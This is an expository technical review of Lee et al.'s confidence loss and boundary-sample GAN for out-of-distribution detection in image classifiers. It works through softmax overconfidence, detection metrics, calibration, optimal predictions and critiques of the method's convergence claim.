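# Training classifiers to give uniform predictions on boundary samples: the method of Lee et al. (2018) and its critics

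## Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar inputs, and how this is measured

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a scanned character as one of the ten digits. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on many labelled examples. The network outputs a probability for every class, and users commonly treat the largest as its confidence in the answer. This measure is unreliable when the input belongs to none of the classes. A network trained on digits will often assign a high probability to one of them when given a letter or a photograph.

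Researchers call such inputs outliers, or out-of-distribution inputs, because they come from a different source than the training data. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution. Outlier detection is closely related to anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that these fields developed separately despite working on much the same problem. Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count noise and pictures of house numbers as far outliers, and photographs from the related collection CIFAR-100 as near outliers. Near outliers are probably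 harder to detect and may matter more. The paper's example is a diagnostic system that confidently diagnoses a known disease when the patient has a new one.

In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017, presented at ICLR 2018), Lee, Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy that generates artificial samples at the edge of the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes on them. They expected the low confidence to extend to everything beyond that edge. Much of the later argument is about whether it does and which measurements would settle the question.

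### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a picture yields the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities, 0.67.

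Training compares these probabilities with the label using the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. If it shows a horse, the loss is 2.41. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all training examples.

The usual label puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the others, and no finite logits reach that target exactly. Larger logits therefore keep reducing the loss after the answer is right. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87 and cuts the loss to 0.14; doubling them again gives 0.98 and 0.02. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, the remaining way to reduce the loss is to become more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave this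 as part of the reason networks of the time were overconfident even on ordinary test images.

### What the loss leaves open

The training loss is an average over the training examples only, so if these are all cats, dogs and horses, a picture of a ship does not affect it. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if they give completely different outputs for the ship. A network's output for the ship is a by-product of how the fitted function happens to continue outside the training data.

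Softmax gives a classifier no way to abstain, because the probabilities must sum to one. As *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) puts it, there is no "none of the above". Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption, under which a model of cats and dogs implicitly treats the world as containing only cats and dogs. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence doesn't show whether an input matches every class poorly. For example, the logits −8, −9 and −10 give the first class the same probability, 0.67, as 2, 1 and 0 do, although every class scores much lower.

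The output is uniform, with one third for each class, only when the three logits are equal, and ordinary training has no term that would make them equal on a ship. Even small differences between the logits make the output uneven, because the exponential magnifies them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a softmax layer can learn intermediate probabilities where the classes overlap in the training data, but fails to lower its confidence far from that data.

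### The maximum-softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fed it random Gaussian noise. The network's mean confidence on the noise was 91%. Later papers repeat this example, and Lee and colleagues cite the figure on their first page.

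Noise sometimes produces much lower confidence. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* that a conventionally trained MNIST classifier had a mean confidence of only 11% on their noise images, barely above the 10% minimum for ten classes. The same network averaged 82% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Their conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 98% on its own test images, 84% on house numbers and 87% on uniform noise. The 91% figure is therefore specific to one network and one kind of noise, but overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is still easy to reproduce ten years later.

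Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence on outliers, though too high to take at face value, tended to be lower than confidence on in-distribution inputs. They therefore proposed a simple detector, now known as the maximum-softmax baseline, which flags an input as an outlier if the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence serves here as a detection score, a number used only to separate outliers from in-distribution inputs.

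Confidence is an imperfect score for detecting outliers, even in principle. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall that the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, the density of outliers at an input divided by the density of in-distribution data there. That ratio does not depend on how hard the input is to classify. A blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog deserves low confidence, so the baseline may flag it even though it is in-distribution. The baseline can also miss outliers. The plain CIFAR-100 classifier of Tang and colleagues averaged 83% confidence on its own test images and 92% on noise.

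### KL divergence and generative adversarial networks

Training a classifier towards a uniform output requires a measure of how far a prediction is from uniform. Lee and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and equals zero only when they coincide. With U for the uniform distribution over K classes and P for the prediction, it is

KL(U ‖ P) = Σ (1/K) · ln( (1/K) / P(k) ),

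where the sum runs over the classes k. The prediction 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 has a divergence of 0.31 from uniform. The sharper prediction from the logits 8, 4 and 0 has a divergence of 2.92. The order of the two distributions matters: with P first and U second, the sharper prediction scores only 1.01, and no three-class prediction can exceed ln 3, about 1.10. With U first there is no upper limit, since the divergence grows without bound as any class probability approaches zero. The confidence loss of Lee and colleagues adds this divergence, measured on outliers, to the ordinary cross-entropy.

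The outliers come from a modified generative adversarial network (GAN), a design introduced by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into samples, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample x came from the real data. Training alternates between updating D to raise the average of ln D(x) over real data plus the average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over generated samples, and updating G to lower the second of these averages. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the optimum occurs when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. In practice, a generator that trains too far ahead of its discriminator can collapse into producing nearly the same sample from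 many different random numbers. Lee and colleagues changed the objective because an ideal GAN's samples would be indistinguishable from training data and therefore unsuitable as outliers.

### Measuring detection

A detector can err by rejecting an in-distribution input or by accepting an outlier, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The most common summary, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting half. For example, if four in-distribution images have confidences 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three outliers have 0.92, 0.70 and 0.50, the in-distribution image scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, which papers usually print as 75. Random scores give 50, and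 perfect separation gives 100.

By this measure, the 2016 baseline did well on the data of its time, scoring 95, for example, at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. On a harder set of comparisons in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), it averages 81.6 over five outlier collections, from 72.1 on the hardest to 88.4 on the easiest.

Other measures fix the threshold so that 95% of one group falls on the correct side, and then report what happens to the other group. Papers disagree about which group comes first. Consider a detector tested on 100 in-distribution images and 100 outliers:

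| Confidence | In-distribution images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.90 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 35 | 25 |
| below 0.60 | 5 | 70 |

Lee and colleagues treat in-distribution data as the positive class and choose a threshold that accepts 95% of it, which here is 0.60. They then report the true negative rate (TNR), the share of outliers that the detector rejects, which is 70% at this threshold. Others who use this convention often report the false positive rate (FPR95) instead, which is the share of outliers that the detector accepts, in this case 30%.

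Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as the positive class. To catch 95% of the outliers, the threshold must rise to 0.90. Their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers at that threshold, which is 40%. The 30% and 40% figures are both correct for the same detector, but they measure different errors. Subtracting Lee and colleagues' TNR from 100 gives the rate of missed outliers, which is not comparable to the false alarm rate that Hendrycks and colleagues report as FPR95. AUROC is unaffected because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

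Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers count in-distribution data as positive, others count outliers as positive, and some never state their choice. Papers still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts in-distribution data as positive, while Paplhám and colleagues count outliers.

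An operator can set Lee and colleagues' threshold from in-distribution data alone, before any outlier arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues' threshold depends on the outliers in the test and changes from one collection to the next, so a deployed system cannot set its threshold this way. However, a fixed threshold can miss many more outliers from some collections than from others. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the maximum-softmax baseline, on a CIFAR-10 network with a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. It missed 4% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and 51% of the house numbers.

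### Ranking and calibration

Calibration measures how well confidence values work as probabilities, which these detection measures do not. A classifier is well calibrated if, among 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95, and 48 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. The other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.65, and 24 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

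AUROC and FPR95, two measures of detection, depend only on how a score ranks the inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that two scores have the same AUROC on every pair of distributions if and only if a strictly increasing function converts one into the other, and that such scores also have the same FPR95. Such a conversion can still change calibration, because it changes the gap between confidence and accuracy.

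A detector can therefore be perfect while its probabilities are badly wrong. For example, a classifier might give each of 100 in-distribution images a confidence of 0.99 but get only 80 right, and give each of 100 outliers 0.98. Every in-distribution image outranks every outlier, so the AUROC is 100, and a threshold of 0.985 makes no mistakes. Yet the ECE on the in-distribution images is 0.19, and it rises to 0.585 if the outliers are included and every prediction on them counts as wrong. The reverse is also possible. A classifier that assigns 0.8 to every input and is right on 80% of the in-distribution ones has an ECE of zero on them and an AUROC of 50. Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment was a milder case of the first kind. The MNIST network's 91% confidence on noise was far too high as a probability, but the AUROC between digits and noise was still 90.

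The perfect detector in this example is also fragile, since a threshold of 0.975 would let every outlier through. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to AUROC for this reason and propose a measure that rewards a wide gap between the two groups' scores. They concede that this measure does not assess calibration either, because it favours scores near 0 and 1 whether or not those are the right probabilities.

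Temperature scaling, a common correction for confidence values, can also change how inputs rank by confidence. It divides all of a trained classifier's logits by a single constant, which engineers fit on held-out data to improve calibration. This never changes the predicted class. With two classes it also preserves the order of confidences across inputs, but with three or more it can change that order. For example, an input with logits 3, 2 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits 3, 1.2 and 1.2 has a confidence of 0.75. Dividing the logits by 2 changes these confidences to 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses their order. In the comparison in *Exploiting Local Flatness*, temperature scaling raises the baseline's average AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, from 81.6 to 83.4.

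## What the uniform target teaches a classifier

Lee and colleagues began with a weakness of detectors such as the maximum-softmax baseline and ODIN. These detectors work on the outputs of a trained classifier, so they fail if ordinary training has given outliers and in-distribution data similar confidences. Bayesian networks and ensembles of classifiers can also measure uncertainty, but they require more computation. Lee and colleagues wanted to keep a single ordinary classifier and change its training so that the same simple detectors would work better on it.

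### The confidence loss

The loss they proposed is

average of −ln P(y) over labelled examples + β · average of KL(U ‖ P) over outliers.

The second part of the loss is zero only when the classifier gives every outlier equal probabilities for all K classes. Lee et al. call this "zero confidence", although the largest probability is still 1/K. The positive number β sets how much weight the outliers get.

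The divergence is −(1/K) Σ ln P(k) − ln K. Since ln K is a constant, minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the cross-entropy against a target of 1/K for every class. Training therefore treats an outlier much like a labelled example, except that the label is split equally among all the classes. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, observe that drawing a random class label for each outlier would give the same loss on average, but with more noise.

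*Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) had already used the divergence term to train ensembles whose members specialise in different classes. Each of five small networks learned some of the CIFAR-10 classes well, and the KL term pushed it towards a uniform output on images outside its speciality. Lee, Hwang and colleagues then tested the networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs not used in training. "Somewhat surprisingly", they wrote, the outputs were spread widely over the classes there too, while ordinary ensembles were overconfident. This was an early hint that a classifier might carry low confidence over to inputs it had never seen.

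### How the loss moves the logits

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives the derivative of the cross-entropy for any target distribution q. The loss equals ln Σ exp(z_j) − Σ q_k z_k, where z_k is the logit of class k, so its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − q_k, the predicted probability minus the target. The confidence loss uses two targets, which give

- p_k − 1[k = y] on a labelled example, where 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others;
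- β · (p_k − 1/K) on an outlier.

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. The earlier picture has probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse. If it is a labelled cat, the derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so the cat logit rises and the others fall. If it is an outlier and β is 1, the derivatives are 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24, so the cat logit falls and the others rise. The horse logit rises fastest because its probability is furthest below the target.

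With finite logits, a softmax classifier can't give the labelled class a probability of exactly 1, so the gradient of the loss on labelled data never reaches zero. On outliers, where the target is uniform, the gradient is zero once the logits are equal, whatever value they share.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters here. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) describes a "confidence penalty" that puts P first and U second, and applies it to ordinary training data. For the logits 8, 4 and 0, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the top logit is 0.65 with U first but only 0.07 with P first. Doubling the logits changes these to 0.67 and 0.003. The loss would therefore barely correct the outliers on which the network is most confident if P came first, whereas it corrects them most strongly with U first.

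### The best possible prediction

Suppose the classifier were flexible enough to output any probabilities at any input. Write p_in(x) for the density of in-distribution data at an input x, p_out(x) for the density of the training outliers there, and p(k | x, in) for the true probability of class k when x is in-distribution. The part of the loss that depends on the prediction at x is

−p_in(x) Σ p(k | x, in) ln P(k) − β · p_out(x) Σ (1/K) ln P(k).

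Both sums run over the same logarithms, so they combine into one cross-entropy. Its target is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the optimum is

P(k) = r · p(k | x, in) + (1 − r)/K, where r = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + β · p_out(x)).

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this as a theorem, and Meinke and Hein derive the same mixture from a probabilistic model of in-distribution data and outliers. The weight r is the probability that x is in-distribution if outliers are β times as common as in-distribution inputs, so choosing β means making an assumption about how common outliers are.

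With ten classes, and an input whose label would be certain if it were in-distribution, the optimal confidence is r + (1 − r)/10:

| In-distribution density compared with outlier density | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine times as high | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| equal | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| one ninth as high | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Confidence falls smoothly as outliers become more common relative to data. A larger β lowers every confidence value but doesn't change their order. Among inputs whose labels are certain, the optimal classifier therefore ranks by the ratio of data density to outlier density, which is the best possible score for detecting the outliers used in training.

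Inputs with uncertain labels still disturb the ranking, as they do under ordinary training. Suppose an in-distribution image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes and lies where data is nine times as dense as outliers. With β = 1, its optimal confidence is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.46. An input with a certain label has a higher optimal confidence, 0.55, even where outliers are as common as data. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an extreme case, a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. Because one side of the coin is the same in every country, a photograph of that side should get a uniform prediction. If the training outliers are poker chips, they get a uniform prediction too, and no confidence threshold can separate them from that side of the coin.

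In theory β matters for detection only through such uncertain inputs, but real training doesn't follow the theory exactly. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested values of β from 0.1 to 2, using a large collection of varied photographs as training outliers. On CIFAR-10 the choice made little difference. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, the classifiers missed between 14% and 16% of outliers on average over seven test collections. On CIFAR-100 the share missed fell from 52% at β = 0.1 to 33% at β = 2. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and more uncertain labels, which could explain the larger effect, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the practical difficulty of training with a weak outlier term.

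Lee and colleagues worried that the extra term might make the classifier less accurate. In the formula, mixing in the uniform distribution shrinks the gaps between class probabilities but never changes which class is most probable, provided r is above zero, so an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy. A real network has limited capacity and could still lose some, but Lee and colleagues found little sign of this and credited the expressive power of deep networks. In their main experiments, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% on SVHN and from 80.1% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10.

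### Outliers that miss the gaps, and outliers that match the data

At an input where both densities are zero, the formula for r is zero divided by zero. The loss there is zero whatever the classifier predicts, so any prediction is optimal. Training on finite samples constrains predictions at even fewer inputs, because the training set contains only scattered points even where the densities are positive. Everywhere else the network extrapolates, as it does under ordinary training, and its predictions can be badly overconfident. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that common kinds of network become arbitrarily confident far from the data.

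Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend training outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space. Uniform noise does this in principle, since every possible image has some chance of appearing, but the chance of drawing anything like a photograph is so small that it never happens in practice. They trained a separate network, without class labels, to tell CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. It did so perfectly, with an AUROC of 100, but averaged 46 on seven other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. That network did not use the confidence loss, but training with that loss on uniform noise would involve the same shortage of informative samples.

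At the opposite extreme, the outliers follow exactly the same distribution as the data. The two densities are then equal everywhere, r is 1/(1 + β) at every input, and the optimum becomes

P(k) = (1 − ε) · p(k | x, in) + ε/K, with ε = β/(1 + β).

This is label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced to make networks less confident on their own training data. It takes a fraction ε of each label's probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. The paper used ε = 0.1, which corresponds to β = 1/9, on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and reported that this lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. With β = 1, half of each label's probability would be spread evenly, and a ten-class network's target confidence would be 0.55 on even its clearest training images.

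Label smoothing may be useful for other reasons, but it carries no information about where the data ends, because every input with a given label gets the same target. An ideal GAN would be no use here for the same reason. Training on its samples would make the classifier less confident everywhere without teaching it anything about outliers in particular.

### The two-box experiment

Lee and colleagues used a small two-dimensional experiment to argue for training on outliers near the data. They drew each of two classes from a Gaussian distribution and used a classifier with two hidden layers of 500 units. In one run they drew 100 training outliers from a large square, with both coordinates between −50 and 50, and in another they drew 100 from a smaller square, with coordinates between −20 and 20. They plotted the classifier's confidence over the large square.

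The network remained overconfident near the labelled data when the outliers came from the large square. When they came from the small square, it was confident only on the labelled data, and its predictions were close to uniform everywhere else. The difference near the data is unsurprising because the small square has 16% of the large square's area, so only about 16 of the 100 widely scattered outliers would land inside it. Lee et al. expected that enough outliers from the large square would produce the same result.

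No outliers from the second run fell outside the small square, so the loss put no constraint on 84% of the plotted area, and the network extrapolated low confidence across it. Lee et al. concluded that the effect of the boundary "might propagate" to the whole space of outliers. One plot of a two-class problem in the plane is weak evidence for this, because it shows that low confidence can spread outwards from a ring of outliers but gives no reason why it must.

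The claim that sampling only near the boundary takes fewer points is easier to defend. In two dimensions the large square has only about six times the area of the small one, and a few hundred more points would make up the difference. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the larger cube has about 10^1222 times the volume of the smaller, which is too much for any number of random samples to fill.

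### Tests with real outliers

Lee et al. next tried the loss on photographs, still without a generator. They trained VGGNet, a 13-layer image network, once on SVHN with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and once with the two datasets swapped. They compared each network with one trained on cross-entropy alone, using confidence as the detection score. They also tested on three kinds of outliers that the loss had not used: Tiny ImageNet, LSUN scene photographs, and Gaussian noise. The table gives the true negative rate in percent at their usual threshold.

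| Test outliers | SVHN classifier: cross-entropy | SVHN classifier: confidence loss | CIFAR-10 classifier: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 classifier: confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training outliers | 47.4 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 99.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 56.1 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The loss worked as intended for the SVHN classifier. Training it to give uncertain predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs also made its predictions uncertain on other photographs and on noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to recognise house numbers as outliers almost perfectly, but became slightly worse at detecting other photographs. Its true negative rate on LSUN fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. With AlexNet, an older and shallower network, the rate on LSUN fell from 10.7% to 8.1%. Using ODIN instead of plain confidence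 did not prevent the decline, and the rate fell from 13.3% to 7.1%.

The CIFAR-10 failure is more significant given how Lee and colleagues selected their results. They chose β, the learning rate and the batch size using 1,000 images from each outlier collection, and reported the best test result for each method. So the "unseen" collections were not used in the loss, but they may have influenced its settings. This would tend to improve the reported results for the confidence loss, yet it still did worse than plain cross-entropy on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN.

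Bitterwolf and colleagues later repeated the CIFAR-10 test on a stronger network with 95% accuracy, again using SVHN as the training outliers. The plain VGGNet had detected few outliers of any kind, so a weak baseline might have explained the earlier failure. On the stronger network, the confidence loss cut the share of house numbers missed from 48% to 0.03%. The share of LSUN classrooms missed went from 53% to 54%, a difference of five images out of 300. Misses fell by less than three percentage points on CIFAR-100 but rose from 76% to 92% on uniform noise. Detection improved on some outliers, notably smoothed noise, where misses fell from 63% to 41%. The stronger network thus avoided most of the harm to detection of other photographs, but training on house numbers improved it little. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting to SVHN, which is so easy to tell from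 CIFAR-10 that a network can satisfy the loss by learning a few features of house numbers.

### From real outliers to boundary samples

Lee and colleagues attributed the CIFAR-10 failure to SVHN not representing the other outliers in the test. When they compared training outliers on a smaller SVHN classifier, photographs from Tiny ImageNet or LSUN worked better than synthetic noise. They took this as support for their view that outliers near the data are the most useful.

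However, closeness cannot be the whole explanation. The distance between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is the same in both directions, yet training worked in one direction and failed in the other. The variety of the outlier images fits this result better. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles against many backgrounds, so a digit classifier that treats all of them as outliers has learned something about photographs in general, whereas SVHN contains only house numbers. The noise comparison can't separate the two explanations, because photographs are both closer to SVHN than noise is and more varied in content.

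On either reading, choosing the training outliers is a practical problem. In slides on the method, the authors' Algorithmic Intelligence Lab listed one main issue as the almost infinite number of outliers that might be needed to cover the whole space. Choosing a smaller set to suit the test would require knowing in advance which outliers a deployed classifier will meet, an approach Lee et al. call "often infeasible and fragile". The two-box experiment suggested a solution, since a ring of outliers around the data had been enough to lower confidence far beyond it.

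Such a ring has to lie close to the training data without overlapping it. Outliers that overlap the data lower the classifier's confidence on ordinary inputs, and with complete overlap the loss reduces to label smoothing. Outliers that are too far away leave the classifier overconfident just outside its classes. Lee et al. therefore designed their modified GAN to generate samples in the low-density region at the edge of the training data.

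## Generating outliers at the edge of the data

To generate such samples, Lee and colleagues kept the ordinary GAN objective and added the divergence term from the confidence loss.

### The generator's objective

For a fixed classifier with predictions P, the objective is

β · average of KL(U ‖ P) over generated samples + average of ln D(x) over training data + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated samples.

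The discriminator D maximizes this quantity and the generator G minimizes it. The KL term is zero where the classifier's prediction is uniform, so minimizing it moves the generated samples towards inputs the classifier is unsure of. The last term falls as D gives the samples a higher probability of being real, so minimizing it moves them towards the data.

If a ten-class classifier gives a sample in the middle of a class a confidence of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, the divergence is 3.82. With β = 1, this adds 3.82 to the generator's loss, while a discriminator that gives the sample a probability of one half of being real lowers the loss by only 0.69. The total loss is lower for a sample that looks less like the data but leaves the classifier undecided.

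Lee and colleagues justify the KL term by treating exp(KL(U ‖ P)) as a rough proxy for the density of in-distribution data. This works only if the classifier is confident on that data and nowhere else, which ordinary training does not ensure. The proxy also fails on in-distribution inputs with ambiguous labels, where the density may be high even though the prediction is close to uniform.

Later descriptions differ on where the term places the generated samples. Salehi and colleagues put them on the boundary between the data and the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, a 2020 paper that uses the same generator loss for driving scenes, puts them on the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The second description is accurate for a conventionally trained classifier with two classes, because its prediction is uniform on that boundary.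 It is less accurate with ten classes, because the term reaches zero only where all ten tie, and a tie between two classes at 0.49 each still has a divergence of 2.63. If the classifier has already learned to give uniform predictions outside the data, samples anywhere along the edge of the data satisfy the term.

### Where an ideal generator would put its samples

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best discriminator for a given generator is D(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_G(x)), where p_G is the density of generated samples. Substituting this into the objective of Lee and colleagues and minimising over p_G gives, wherever the data density is positive,

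p_G(x) / (p_in(x) + p_G(x)) = A · exp(−β · c(x)).

Here c(x) is the divergence KL(U ‖ P) at x, and A is a constant that makes the generator's probabilities add up to one.

If β = 1 and a ten-class classifier gives 95% of the data a confidence of 0.99 and the remaining 5%, at the edges, a uniform prediction, then by the formula the ideal generator draws about 98% of its samples from that 5%. Within the uncertain region, the generator's density is proportional to the data density, so most samples fall on the inner side, next to the confident region, as Lee and colleagues wanted.

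The result depends on the data having some density beyond the confident region, as Gaussian clusters do. Natural images may lie on thin surfaces in the space of possible images, as Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) point out in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*. Suppose the classifier gives 0.99 on all the data and a uniform prediction everywhere else. The ideal generator then puts about 2% of its samples on the data and the other 98% off it, at any distance. Distance doesn't matter because a perfect discriminator assigns D = 0 to both a slightly distorted cat and a square of pure noise, so ln(1 − D) is zero for both.

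Lee and colleagues argued that the GAN loss should be high for samples far from the boundary. It is, but with a perfect discriminator it is equally high for samples just outside the data. Real discriminators are imperfect and their outputs change gradually between nearby inputs, so they can still move generated samples towards the data. For images, then, how close the samples get to the data seems to depend more on the discriminator's imperfections than on the objective.

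### A classifier in place of a density model

The idea of generating low-density samples came from semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proved that a generator that matches the data perfectly does not improve such a classifier, whereas one that fills the gaps between classes pushes the class boundaries into those gaps. To find low-density regions, Dai, Yang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the probability of an image, and penalised generated images whose probability was above a threshold.

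Lee and colleagues replaced the density model with the classifier, arguing that a density model might not be available and takes a lot of computation to train. The experiments of Dai and colleagues suggest that a density model is sometimes unnecessary, because a GAN that imitates its data badly already produces low-density samples. On MNIST, where the generated digits were realistic, the density penalty reduced the number of test errors from 85.0 to 79.5. On SVHN, where few generated images were realistic even without the penalty, it reduced the error rate only from 4.25% to 4.19%.

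Lee and colleagues first tested their generator with a fixed, pre-trained classifier. On a mixture of two Gaussians, an ordinary GAN covered the dense centres and their modified GAN covered the edges. However, the classifier had already trained on outliers drawn uniformly from a box around the data, so the generator only had to find an edge the classifier had learned, which is easier than finding one from scratch. For MNIST, they pre-trained the classifier with Gaussian noise as outliers. The modified GAN's images looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, though some still resembled digits.

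### Training the three networks in turn

In the full method the classifier and the GAN train together. The joint confidence loss adds the cross-entropy on labelled data to the objective above, and each round of training has three steps:

1. **Discriminator.** Draw a batch of training inputs and a batch of random numbers z, and adjust D to raise the average of ln D(x) + ln(1 − D(G(z))).
2. **Generator.** Draw new random numbers and adjust G to lower the average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) + β · KL(U ‖ P), with P evaluated at G(z). The gradient runs back through the discriminator and the classifier to the pixels of the generated image, and from there to the generator's weights.
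3. **Classifier.** Draw labelled examples and new random numbers, and adjust the classifier to lower the cross-entropy on the labelled examples plus β times the divergence on the generated ones.

The generator and the classifier both lower the KL term. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, a 2018 paper, describes how this term both sends samples to the boundary and regularises the classifier. The drawback is that the classifier learns most from outliers on which it is confident, but the KL term steers the generator towards those on which its prediction is already uniform. Only the GAN term pushes samples back towards regions where the classifier is confident.

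A classifier with random weights usually gives nearly uniform predictions everywhere, so at the start of training the KL term is close to zero and the generator trains much like that of an ordinary GAN. The term begins to affect the generator once the classifier has learned to make confident predictions on some inputs.

### Does the training have to converge?

Lee and colleagues write that the algorithm "monotonically decreases the objective function" and is therefore guaranteed to converge. This argument fails because the discriminator's update in step 1 raises the same objective. The two GAN terms add up to −1.39 when D outputs one half everywhere, and to zero when D separates real from generated samples perfectly. The objective can therefore rise in step 1 and fall in steps 2 and 3 of every round.

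The argument would also imply that every GAN converges, which is false, because it doesn't depend on β. When β = 0, the method just trains a classifier and an ordinary GAN independently.

Mescheder and colleagues give a counterexample with one parameter per network. All the data is at 0, the generator puts all its samples at θ, and the discriminator is a straight line of slope ψ. With infinitesimally small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the two parameters circle the solution θ = ψ = 0 without approaching it. If the generator starts at 1 and the slope at 0, the slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots to −1. In experiments with finite alternating updates, the parameters also moved in stable cycles. The example rules out a general guarantee of convergence for the GAN part of the joint method, but it has no classifier, so it does not prove that the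 joint method cycles.

The convergence proof of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the updates act directly on the generator's distribution. The joint algorithm does not meet these assumptions. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs says that the result does not apply to neural networks, because training changes their weights rather than the distribution itself.

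Theory has advanced since, but it still does not support the claim. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) notes that the standard method of simultaneous descent and ascent converges in only a few restricted settings, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists cycling among the limitations of GANs. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) prove convergence for a redesigned loss, but only if training starts near the solution and includes a penalty on the discriminator's gradients.

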